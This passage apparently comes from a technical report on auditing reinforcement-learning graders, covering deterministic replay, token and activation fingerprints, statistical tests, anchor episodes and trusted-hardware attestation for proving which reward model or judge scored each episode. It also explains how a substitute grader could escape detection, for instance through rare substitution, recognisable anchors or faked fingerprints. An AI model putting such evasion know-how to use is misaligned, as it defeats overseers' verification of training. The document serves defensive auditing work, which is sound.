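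Most direct measurements on reward models concern a different kind of variation, which comes from random noise the models use by design. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), one such model had an average benchmark score of 65.93 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The paper treats ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, as deterministic and reports a single run of it. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, but an auditor needs to know how much each score varies. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that another noise-based reward model rarely changed its choice between two candidates from one draw to the next, even though its scores varied considerably at high noise levels. A stable ranking is therefore not enough for an auditor who compares scores.

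### Making a grader repeat itself exactly

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. It does this by always splitting its sums the same way, even when another split would be faster. With such kernels, the 80 outputs in the Thinking Machines experiment became one, according to a forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Early versions of deterministic inference were slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version and 34.35% on average for its own. In its tests, 50 trials of related prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and always one in deterministic mode. LMSYS also computes the random draws from a seed attached to each request, so a judge running at a temperature above zero still gives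 the same reply on replay.

Two papers from November 2026 reduced the slowdown much further. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the system switches between kernels as the batch changes. By fixing the few values that control the switching, they kept latency at 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead. This added 5.4–6.9% to latency in tests with batches of four, while the batch-invariant kernels in vLLM more than doubled it.

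Fixing the batch shape works because the kernels then only have to be position-invariant, and many fast kernels already are. *CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel position-invariant if moving a request within a batch of fixed shape doesn't change that request's output.

Another approach is to run the model normally and check its tokens against a deterministic recomputation. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, checks every token. Chu and colleagues check only the near-ties, which cut the extra time for Llama-3.1-8B from 64.6% to 29.0%. But their method needs a threshold calibrated for each model, and a near-tie outside the threshold could still change. Kernels whose results cannot vary are better for an auditor who wants to treat every mismatch as suspicious.

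This overhead would apply only to the grading servers. Most of the measurements are of models that write text, whereas a reward model only reads it, so its overhead could be higher or lower. Developers also have their own reason to accept the overhead, because determinism can make training more stable. When Xin and colleagues used the same kernels for training and for writing answers, a bf16 training run that had collapsed with the standard settings stayed stable.

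To replay a score exactly, the auditor must use the same processor type and software as the original run, as well as the same model. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists supported processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, but a score computed on one make may not match a score computed on another. The log should therefore record the hardware used for each call, and the developer should keep some of that hardware available until the audit ends.

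### Replaying each kind of grader

A learned reward model is the simplest neural grader to replay, because it reads the logged text in one pass and the auditor then compares the new score with the logged one. The auditor has to run the model at the declared precision. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), production systems score with reward models compressed to 8 bits, so replaying one at 16 bits would produce different scores even if nobody had substituted another grader.

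The log should also keep every digit of the score. Between 4 and 8, bf16 numbers are spaced about 0.03 apart, so scores from two slightly different reward models can round to the same value. Storing a 32-bit score helps only if the model computed it at that precision. Otherwise the service has to log something more detailed along with the score, such as a fingerprint of the model's internal state.

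With an AI judge, the auditor should compare the whole reply, not only the score, because two judges scoring from 1 to 10 will often give the same score but rarely write the same 200 words. If the judge runs in deterministic mode, the auditor can regenerate the reply from the logged seed and require an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor can feed the logged reply back into the judge and check each token given the logged tokens before it, so that a near-tie between two tokens early in the reply does not cause mismatches in the rest. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is also three to five times faster than regenerating the reply.

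A grading program rerun in the declared software environment should return exactly the logged score. The exceptions are tests that use random data, run several threads at once or finish close to the time limit. The declaration can specify the random data, and the log can record how long each test took. If an answer took 119 seconds under a 120-second limit, a timeout on replay is only weak evidence that the logged score is wrong.

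Agreement is also weak evidence when there are only two possible scores. Suppose half of all answers should pass and a substitute grader passes everything. Only half of the substituted calls would show a mismatch, so d, the chance that one replay exposes a substitution, would be 0.5. Hashing the full output of the tests, not just the verdict, would raise d.

If a judge searches the web or uses other tools, the auditor cannot rerun it with live tools, because pages and search results change. The grading service has to record everything the tools returned, so that the auditor can replay the judge with those records instead. The replay tests whether the judge makes the same searches and produces the same verdict from the recorded material. It doesn't show that the material was genuine, so the auditor needs separate evidence of that, such as an archived copy of the page or a record signed by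 the search service.

### Checking a judge's reply token by token

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how implausible each logged token is, given the seed. Most inference engines pick a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is the noise, which the seed determines. The auditor recomputes these totals and finds the token t̂ with the highest one. If the logged token is t*, its score is:

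δ = min(z_t̂ − z_t*, Δ_max)

The score is zero if the tokens match. Otherwise it measures how far the logged token fell short, capped at Δ_max so that rare extremes don't dominate an average.

Suppose a judge runs at a temperature of 0.7 and the log contains a score of 6. On replay, the logits for 6 and 7 are 2.1 and 2.0, and the noise terms are 0.3 and 0.5. Adding 0.7 times the noise to each logit gives totals of 2.31 and 2.35, so the auditor would have drawn a 7. The gap is only 0.04, which rounding could easily explain. If the log instead contained a 9, with a logit of −1.0 and noise of 0.2, its total would be −0.86 and the gap would be 3.21. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on honest configurations, fewer than one token in 10,000 had a gap that large.

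In most of the honest tests, over 98% of tokens matched. Many tokens are almost certain to be chosen, though, so 76–85% still matched with the wrong seed, and 92–93% with the model compressed to 4 bits. The auditor therefore learns more from the size of the gaps, averaged over many tokens, than from the number of mismatches.

Token-DiFR distinguished the 4-bit model from the declared one using 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sample from the 4-bit model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sample from the declared model. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate work in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

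These results suit an audit of a server that is wrong on every call. If a substitute answered only one call in 10,000, almost all the tokens in an average over many replies would come from the declared grader, so the auditor has to test each reply separately. A reply with 300 tokens of reasoning may provide enough evidence for that, but a single digit does not. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a high d at the very low false-alarm rate that a sample of 30,000 replays requires.

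Looking at the largest gaps helps detect rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For one model, the average gap did not reveal the bug. When they ignored every gap below the 99.99th percentile, 10,000 tokens were enough to separate runs with the bug perfectly from those without it.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal state

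Tokens and scores are coarse evidence of which computation ran, because quite different computations can produce the same token or score. A model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, show differences even when the output matches.

Activation-DiFR compresses these numbers into a short list by multiplying them by a random matrix that the grading service and the auditor both know. The auditor recomputes the list and measures the distance between the two:

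distance = ‖P·a − P·â‖

Here, a is the service's list of activations, â is the auditor's, and P is the matrix. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, without the seed. This method suits reward models, which generate no text but process hundreds or thousands of input tokens, any of which can supply a fingerprint.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed the kind of fingerprint used in *INTELLECT-2*. For one token in every 32, the service records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large values the least. Each record takes 258 bytes, so storing one per call in a run the size of R1-Zero's would take about 1.4 GB.

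On replay, the auditor compares the scale and the digits of the 128 numbers. Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if more than 38 of the numbers differ in scale, or if the digits of the rest differ too much. Honest runs on different processors and software never had more than 28 mismatches in scale. A different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as "always praise tacos", produced at least 67. The gap between 28 and 67 leaves ample room for a threshold, but Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt or light additional training would be much harder to detect. This matters for checking a grader because someone might use light additional training to make a substitute reward model.

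When the grader is an AI judge, activation fingerprints also cannot show that the declared model wrote the reply. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model has these activations when it reads the reply, and the service could compute the same fingerprint from text that came from elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues call this evidence of reconstructability, not generation. To fake it, the service would also have to run the declared model, but the extra computation would not deter an insider. An audit of a judge therefore needs both the fingerprint and the seeded token check. A reward model's score is computed directly from its activations, so the auditor can apply the score head to them and confirm that the result matches the logged score.

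IMMACULATE, the audit scheme of Guo and colleagues, compares the logits that the service committed to with those that a full-precision copy of the model computes for the same tokens. It converts both sets of logits to probabilities and measures the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The auditor flags a reply if this distance exceeds a set limit at too many tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest bf16 runs, at 1.7% when the model ran in 8 bits, and at 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced it.

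### Setting the tolerance

If the grader cannot run deterministically, the auditor should score a set of calibration inputs repeatedly before the run, on every permitted type of hardware and at different loads. The largest differences among these scores determine the tolerance. The developer then includes the tolerance in the declaration, so that nobody can argue after a mismatch that the noise is larger than expected.

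The auditor should control the calibration, because a noisy setup produces a loose tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest implementation of a mixture-of-experts model differed from the reference about as much as a version with 8-bit intermediate storage did, and they left it out of their baseline. Even without it, pooling results from two types of processor hid a small change in sampling temperature that was detectable when the auditor's hardware matched the server's. A separate tolerance for each combination of hardware and software is therefore better than one for the whole run.

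Very low false-alarm rates are difficult to measure. To show with 95% confidence that honest replays exceed the tolerance less than once in 100,000 times, an auditor would need about 300,000 honest replays, all within the tolerance. Guo and colleagues had only 1,500 test queries, so they estimated the rate by extrapolating from the largest distances they saw. Their estimate was below one in 100,000, but it assumes that larger distances, which they did not observe, follow the same pattern.

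A mismatch shows that something differed from the declaration, but it doesn't identify the cause. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running a Llama model, two of those that diverged were using an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. Using an older template in a training run would still breach the declaration, though probably by accident.

### A substitute that almost always agrees

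Someone could train a copy of the declared reward model a little further, so that it gives slightly higher scores to answers favouring one company. The two reward models would still agree closely on most inputs. Using the copy on those inputs would barely affect what the model being trained learns, although it would falsify the claim that the declared grader scored every episode. The auditor has to find the few calls where the difference in scores affects training.

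Detection rates depend on how much two graders disagree. At a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, Guo and colleagues caught the 8-billion-parameter substitute in 99% of replies to one set of factual questions but only 42% of replies to school maths problems. The two models probably write out simple arithmetic similarly.

With exact replay, even slight additional training should be visible, since it changes the weights and therefore almost always some digits of the activations. With a tolerance, d depends on how the shift in the score compares with the noise. Suppose the difference between an honest score and its replay follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. To keep false alarms to one in 100,000, the auditor has to accept differences of up to about 4.4s. If a substitute raises a score by b, then:

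d = P(|b + noise| > 4.4s)

| Shift in the score (b) | d | Replays for 95% confidence if 1% of calls shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0.03% | 945,000 |
| 2s | 0.8% | 38,000 |
| 3s | 8% | 3,800 |
| 4s | 34% | 890 |
| 6s | 94% | 320 |

In the top row, the replays would also produce about nine false alarms, so the auditor could not tell which mismatches mattered. A shift inside the tolerance may still do harm, because DeepSeek's formula can magnify a tiny difference between nearly equal scores.

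Adding up the differences can reveal a bias that no single replay would. For each call, the auditor subtracts the replayed score from the logged one and keeps the sign. Honest differences should mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average over n calls is s/√n. If a share f of the calls has scores raised by b, the average rises by f × b. To keep false alarms to one in 1,000 and catch the bias 95% of the time, the auditor needs about:

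n = (4.7 × s / (f × b))²

If every score on a subject is too high by 1s, summing needs about 23 replays on that subject, while checking each replay against the tolerance would take more than 9,000. This advantage disappears as f falls, because n grows as 1/f². The auditor needs about 2,200 replays at f = 10% and more than 2 billion at f = 0.01%. Summing is therefore useful for detecting a steady bias in a group of calls that the auditor can define, but almost useless for detecting a few altered calls scattered through a run.

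Even in an honest run, the average difference between recomputed and logged scores may not be exactly zero if the auditor's hardware differs from the developer's. The auditor can allow for this by comparing one subject's average with that of other subjects graded on the same servers. Testing many subjects also makes a false alarm more likely. With 100 subjects and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 for each, an honest run has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one, so the auditor should test a second sample after any alarm.

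The same reasoning works for pass-or-fail scores. If the replay uses the same setup as the original, chance is as likely to turn a pass into a fail as a fail into a pass. Suppose 50 verdicts change on replay, and 40 of them were passes in the log. Chance alone would produce 40 or more logged passes out of 50 only about once in 80,000 times.

### Changing one part of the input

Replay cannot show that a grader received text it should not have, because the replay includes the same text. Redwood Research therefore proposes changing only the chain of thought in randomly chosen episodes and checking whether the reward changes. If the grader never receives the chain of thought, the reward should stay the same apart from noise.

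The auditor has to run the developer's whole reward procedure, including the code that builds the grader's prompt, because such leaks begin there. The auditor scores the original episode several times to measure the noise, replaces its reasoning with that of another episode, and scores it again. Redwood Research expects that a program can flag changes larger than the noise. If the grader is deterministic, scoring each version once is enough, and any difference is evidence of a leak.

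An unchanged reward is weaker evidence, since a grader can read the reasoning and still give the same score. If changing the reasoning changes the hash of the grader's input, the grader received the reasoning, whether or not it affected the score. The change in reward measures the size of that effect.

Sampling by environment makes the test more likely to catch small leaks, because each environment has its own code. If a leak affected 0.01% of episodes, 1,500 random tests across a run would usually miss it. Ten tests in each of 150 environments would find it if it affected every episode in one environment. If a leak appears only for certain requests within an environment, as in Anthropic's smallest case, the tests would need to include those requests too.

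An auditor can use the same method to look for a hidden preference by changing only the name of a company or country in an answer. The auditor sends both versions through the live grading service and also scores them with a trusted copy of the declared grader. If the trusted copy gives both versions 4.0 but the service gives them 4.4 and 4.0, something other than the declared grader is probably producing the service's scores. Any constant offset caused by differences between the service's hardware and the auditor's cancels out when one service score is subtracted from the other.

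## Can a substitute grader be detected from the logged scores alone?

Statistical tests on the logged scores can sometimes reveal a substitute grader without anyone rerunning the declared one, if the substitute scored a large share of the run or most of one subject. The tests would usually miss a substitute that answered 1 call in 10,000.

An auditor would rely on such tests when replay is impossible or too expensive. If the judge is another company's service, that company may refuse to share the weights. The developer may also have deleted the grader's inputs to save storage. Some judges write thousands of words before each mark, which makes even 30,000 replays expensive. Scores take up little space, and an ordinary computer can test millions of them in minutes.

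### How graders differ

| Property of the log | How a substitute might differ | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Higher average, more extreme marks | The model in training has improved |
| Rounding and ties | Half marks, extra decimal places | A change in how the program stores numbers |
| Relation to length and topic | Long answers or one subject gain more | The answers themselves have changed |
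| Agreement on repeated items | The same answer gets different scores more often | The judge samples its replies at random |
| Response time | A smaller model replies sooner | Lighter load on the server |
| A judge's wording | Different phrases or layout | A different mix of tasks |

AI judges have recognisable scoring habits. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) had nine judges score the same 120 items three times each. Each judge scored consistently across the repeats, though the judges barely agreed with one another. A classifier given only the rubric scores identified the correct judge 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 with 99.6% accuracy. Some of these habits are simply leniency or harshness. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that the average bias of AI models evaluating merchant risk assessments ranged from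 −0.33 to +0.77 points.

An accuracy of 77.1% is far too low for judging single calls. If the classifier made errors at the same rate for every judge, and a substitute answered 0.01% of the calls in a run of R1-Zero's size, the classifier would flag about 410 of the substitute's calls and 1.2 million of the declared grader's.

Altered versions of one model are harder to tell apart than different models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports training classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit versions, with 10,000 samples from each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A single score contains less information than a page of text, so a classifier given only one score is unlikely to do better.

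The grading prompt also affects the distribution of scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini marked identical answers on thirteen numerical scales, and its marks shifted with the scale even after conversion to a common 0–100 range. An odd distribution may therefore come from an edited prompt rather than a substitute grader, though editing the prompt would also breach the declaration.

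Scoring the same item more than once gives only weak evidence of a substitute if the declared grader samples its scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge sampling at a temperature of 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. At those rates, a substitute that answered a random 1% of calls would lower agreement between repeats by only 0.2 percentage points, and an auditor would need about 260,000 repeated pairs to detect the drop. If the declared grader is deterministic, a single disagreement between repeats would be suspicious.

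The wording of a judge's explanation can identify the model that wrote it without showing where the score came from. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for summaries and answers in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. They trained models to favour secret lists of words when summarising their reasoning, so that an auditor with the key could check which model wrote a summary. They warn that this does not establish which model wrote the answer if a separate process produced it.

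### Four kinds of test

Each test starts with a null hypothesis, which describes what would be true if nothing were wrong, and measures how unusual the log would be if that hypothesis held. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference.

A two-sample test has the null hypothesis that two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy:

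MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are outputs from a trusted copy of the model, q and q′ are outputs from the service under test, k measures how similar two outputs are, and E means the average. If both sources are the same, the terms cancel. To see how large the distance could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the outputs between the two sets and recomputes the distance.

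If we set k to 1 when two scores are equal and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in the share of answers that get each score. Suppose the declared grader gives half the answers a 6 and half a 7, while a substitute gives 30% a 6 and 70% a 7. The MMD is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the substitute supplies only 1% of the scores, each share moves by 0.002, and the MMD drops to 0.000008.

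Gao and colleagues compare only outputs for the same prompt. An auditor should do the same where possible, because two graders can give each score equally often but to different answers. With ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It also detected light additional training more than half the time after 42 steps, even when that training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. In all these experiments, though, the altered model wrote every reply.

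A rank test has the null hypothesis that each logged output is a typical draw from what the declared model would produce. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy, then find where the single reply ranks among the 100. Applied to a judge, suppose 30 trusted runs give an answer a 6, 50 give it a 7 and 20 give it an 8. A logged 7 then gets a random rank between 0.30 and 0.80, which deals with ties. Over many answers, an honest judge's ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, while a lenient substitute's gather near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

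ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of answers and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The test needs only one logged score per answer, but the auditor has to run the declared judge many times on each answer. It therefore suits a judge whose random seed nobody recorded. If the seed was recorded, the token comparison of Karvonen and colleagues is stricter, because the seed almost completely determines the output.

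Change-point detection tests whether scoring has changed since monitoring began. A common method is to rerun an ordinary test after each new score, but this causes many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that one such test, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised an alarm in 75% of score streams where nothing had changed. Li instead treats the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by a factor after each score. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. This method could detect a grader upgrade in the middle of a run, but not a substitution that began at the first step and continued at a steady rate.

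A mixture model treats the log as a blend of two graders, with the null hypothesis that the second grader's share is zero. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, count "tells", which are replies that the declared model rarely gives. In the notation used here, their estimate of the substitution rate is:

f = (t − a) / (q − a)

The share of episodes scored by the substitute, f, is about (t − a)/(q − a), where t is the observed share of tells, a is the declared model's usual share and q is the substitute's. If a is 1%, q is 40% and t is 3%, then f is about 5%. If the substitute is unknown, setting q to 1 gives a lower bound on f, here 2%. Among pairs of models that differed enough to test, the method detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. For substitutes it had sampled beforehand, it estimated the substituted share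 to within 4 percentage points. That error is 400 times as large as a substitution rate of 0.01%.

The best sign of a substitute grader is a score that the declared grader cannot give. A judge told to use whole numbers should never return 7.5, and a reward model that outputs bf16 numbers cannot return 5.01. If a substitute scored 0.01% of episodes and 40% of its scores were ones the declared grader could not give, an auditor would need about 58,000 scores for a 90% chance of finding at least one such score. If the declared grader also gave such scores 1% of the time, the auditor would need about 56 million for the same chance of detecting the substitute.

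### What API-TAIL found

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tested audits of services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The main difficulty is that honest services run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature or a penalty on repeated words, so the null hypothesis has to cover a range of honest set-ups.

API-TAIL uses the claimed model's weights to measure how unusual each reply is:

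z = Σ(u_t − h_t) / √(Σv_t)

The surprisal u_t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token t, and it has expected value h_t and variance v_t. Different settings move the z of all replies together, so the program first finds the temperature that brings the total z closest to zero, then counts the replies whose z is still above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and took the highest threshold that any of them required.

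The test flagged none of 26 ordinary honest services in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. Its power depended heavily on the substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and replies of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
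| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same model on different services. Doubling the number of requests raised power against 10% substitution to 93% for the outside provider but left it at zero for the developer's platform. In a comparison using short replies, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power against 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same honest configurations.

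A grading audit can borrow the method of removing shifts that affect everything and then looking for individual outliers. It can also set its alarm threshold using the honest case most likely to trigger a false alarm. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that penalise repetition, false alarms for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9% with short replies.

The reported power does not carry over to scores, because a 400-token reply gives 400 chances to detect a different model, while a score is only one number. API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so applying it to a judge's written replies would be a form of replay. Removing shared shifts would hide a substitute that added half a point to every answer on one subject. The lowest substitution rate in the study was 5%, which is 500 times 0.01%.

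### How many scores a test needs

The formula for adding up replay differences also works for the logged scores themselves, except that s is now the standard deviation of all the scores instead of the replay noise. If a substitute raises a share f of the scores by b, an auditor who knows the honest average and wants 90% power with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% needs about:

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × s / (f × b))²

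If 1% of scores rise by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting the change takes about 86,000 scores. At a substitution rate of 0.1%, it takes 8.6 million, more than all the scores in R1-Zero's run. By comparison, replay can need as few as 300 calls to detect a substitution rate of 1%.

The auditor needs more than 86,000 scores if the honest average is unknown or the scores are correlated. If the auditor has to estimate the average from another sample, each sample must contain about 171,000 scores. Answers to the same task also tend to get similar scores. With 16 answers per task and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the auditor would need about 730,000 scores even if the average were known.

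Redwood Research suggested that OpenAI publish a similar measure for its accidental grading of the chain of thought. The measure would be the average change in a grader's score from seeing the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. It would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

An auditor who has the answers but cannot afford to run the declared grader can use a cheap judge to reduce the number of scores needed. Li's monitor runs a cheap judge on every item, at an eighth of the price per call, and uses the expensive judge only on a sample. If the cheap judge's marks explained 75% of the variance in the logged scores, the remaining standard deviation would be half as large, and the auditor would need about 21,000 scores instead of 86,000.

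### Scores also drift under an honest grader

Reinforcement learning is supposed to raise scores, so the average changes even when the declared grader scores every episode. If it rises steadily by one standard deviation over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, it rises by 0.01 standard deviations every 104 steps, as much as the substitution in the calculation above would move it. Those 104 steps produce only about 53,000 scores, so by the time the auditor has collected 86,000, training has moved the average further than the substitution did. The change may also be uneven, for example if the mix of tasks changes or the model starts writing longer answers.

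Comparing servers at the same training step largely avoids this problem. If the router assigns calls at random, every server receives answers of similar quality from the same version of the model, so servers running the same grader should give the same distribution of scores. Suppose one of eight servers has loaded an old grader that scores 0.1 standard deviations too high on average. A test would detect this with 90% power from about 1,600 of that server's scores, even after correcting for testing all eight servers. In R1-Zero's run, the server would produce that many scores in about 26 steps. This comparison works only if the log identifies the server correctly and the substitution affects some servers more than others.

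Comparing scores within a domain prevents a change in the mix of tasks from being mistaken for a change in grading, and makes a substitution confined to a few domains easier to detect. If a substitute raised every score in one of 100 equal domains by one standard deviation, a test of the overall average would need 86,000 scores to detect it. Testing each domain separately would take about 21 scores per domain, or 2,100 in total, provided the auditor knew each domain's average score under the declared grader. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that tested each topic separately did.

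### Anchor episodes

An anchor episode is a test item with a known score from the declared grader, mixed in among real grader calls. Because the item stays fixed while the model trains, a shift in its score suggests that the grader has changed.

Li used this method to determine whether a score had fallen because the product got worse or because the judge changed. The monitor regularly sent the current judge an item from a fixed set that people had already marked. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the changed judge in all 60 trials. When a stricter prompt also shifted the main scores, its diagnosis was correct in 110 of 120 trials. Both changes affected every call.

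Finding rare substitutions takes as many anchors as replayed episodes, at least 30,000 at a substitution rate of 0.01%. But with anchors, nobody has to rerun the grader after the run or give the auditor its weights. The company that owns a commercial judge could score the anchors before the run under the auditor's supervision.

The auditor needs fresh anchors as training continues, because answers from the first week may differ greatly from answers from the last. The training program must keep anchor scores away from the optimiser, or the anchors would change the model. The auditor can publish a hash of the anchor list in advance and reveal the list afterwards, so that the extra calls don't look like discarded attempts.

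If someone can recognise the anchors, good results on them don't show how the other calls were graded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how commercial services could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Recognisable anchors still help to detect accidents, because a server with an outdated grader will use it on anchors and real calls alike. To detect substitution by an insider, anchors have to come from the same kinds of tasks and answers as real calls and arrive by the same route. Each should appear only once, unlike the items in Li's fixed set. The auditor can give an independent team a mixture of anchors and real calls beforehand and check whether the team can pick out the anchors more often than chance.

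Anchors also have to cover the behaviour that changed. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested whether evaluators detect tampering with an AI system's outputs. A test suite detected tampering where it exercised the altered behaviour, but elsewhere evaluators accepted nearly all the outputs. A more capable evaluator did not help. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of tampered outputs, compared with 88.6% for a set of simple rules. *When Rubrics Backfire* similarly found that natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric preserved benchmark results but reduced accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%. The auditor therefore needs anchors in every domain and should test each domain's results separately.

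### Choosing where to replay

A substitute grader used only on rare inputs can leave every overall statistic almost unchanged. If it raised 530 scores in R1-Zero's run by one standard deviation each, the run's average would move by 0.0001 standard deviations, while chance would typically move it by about 0.0004. Splitting the log by subject helps only if a category matches the affected inputs.

These tests are most useful for finding accidents that affect many calls, such as an outdated server or a changed prompt, and for deciding where to replay. An inconclusive alarm can still help with that decision, because a ranking of domains only has to be clearly better than guesswork. Score tests might well produce such a ranking when a substitute has shifted most of the scores in a domain. The auditor should still draw some replays at random from the whole run, because the tests would miss a small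 or scattered substitution.

When replay is impossible, an alarm is a reason to ask for the server's start-up records or to have the judge's owner rescore the suspicious answers. If no test raises an alarm, the auditor should report the smallest shift each test could have detected, for the whole run and for each domain.

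## Can trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof show which grader answered?

Trusted hardware can sign each score with a key that only approved software can use. This produces evidence while the grader is running, whereas replay and statistical tests examine scores that a server has already returned. On recent graphics processors, this approach slows a well-configured server by about 1–3%, so a developer could use it for every grader call. But the auditor has to trust the chips, and the developer usually owns them and controls the building they are in. A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting the chips, but in 2026 it takes about two minutes to prove one score from a large reward model, so proofs are practical only for a sample of scores.

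### How a grading server shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what software it loaded. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's administrators cannot read or alter what is inside. Remote attestation is the protocol an outside party uses to check the signed statement. Two TEEs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, each protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's graphics processors can join the protected area, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that they need TDX or SEV-SNP to do so.

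Attestation begins when the server starts. The machine hashes each layer of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and then the operating system and the grading program. It adds each hash to a register, which software can extend but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

R_old and R_new are the register's values before and after the step, and H and ‖ mean the same as before. A change to any component changes the final value, and nothing that loads later can change it back.

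The grader's weights usually load after this, from ordinary storage, so the grading program has to hash them as it copies them into protected memory, and must not start grading if the hash differs from the declared one. Tsyrulnikov (2026) warns in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft internet standard for signed records of AI outputs, that a model's hash in such a record doesn't by itself show that the server loaded or ran that model. An auditor also has to check the code that loaded the weights.

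The graphics processor signs its own report on its firmware, using a key derived from a unique key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. The main processor and the graphics processor also set up shared keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.

Next, the auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The grading program creates a pair of signing keys inside the protected area and puts a hash in a field that the processor will sign along with the registers. In simplified form, Tsyrulnikov's method for Intel processors is:

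report data = H(label ‖ public key ‖ nonce)

The nonce shows that the processor signed the statement after the auditor asked for it. The public key links later signatures to the software recorded in the registers, because the matching private key never leaves the protected area. Tsyrulnikov requires the program to use this private key only to sign receipts.

The auditor can now check the chip makers' signatures, compare the registers with the approved values, and confirm that debugging is off. As Tsyrulnikov notes, an auditor who arrives after the run cannot rely on somebody else's nonce. The nonce could instead be a value from a public randomness beacon. Nobody could have known that value before the beacon published it, so the statement must have been signed after that. Lodging the signed statement with the log's witnesses would show that the statement existed soon afterwards.

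After these checks, the grading program can use its protected key to sign a receipt for every score. In Tsyrulnikov's format, each receipt includes a hash of the processor's statement, so an auditor can trace the receipt to one start-up of one server.

### What to measure besides the weights

A server with the right weights can still return the wrong score. The measurement also has to cover everything else that can affect the score:

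| Item | What could happen if nobody measured it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and rubric | The declared judge follows other instructions | Store them in the measured software image, or put their hash in each receipt |
| Engine code | The program alters a score or returns a stored one | Measure the image and let the auditor rebuild it from source |
| Adapters | Extra weights change the grader while the base file still matches | Hash them at loading, and block later loading |
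| Decoding settings and seed rule | The judge samples its replies differently | Fix them in the measured configuration |
| Rule for reading the score | A default score replaces the judge's mark | Include it in the measured code |
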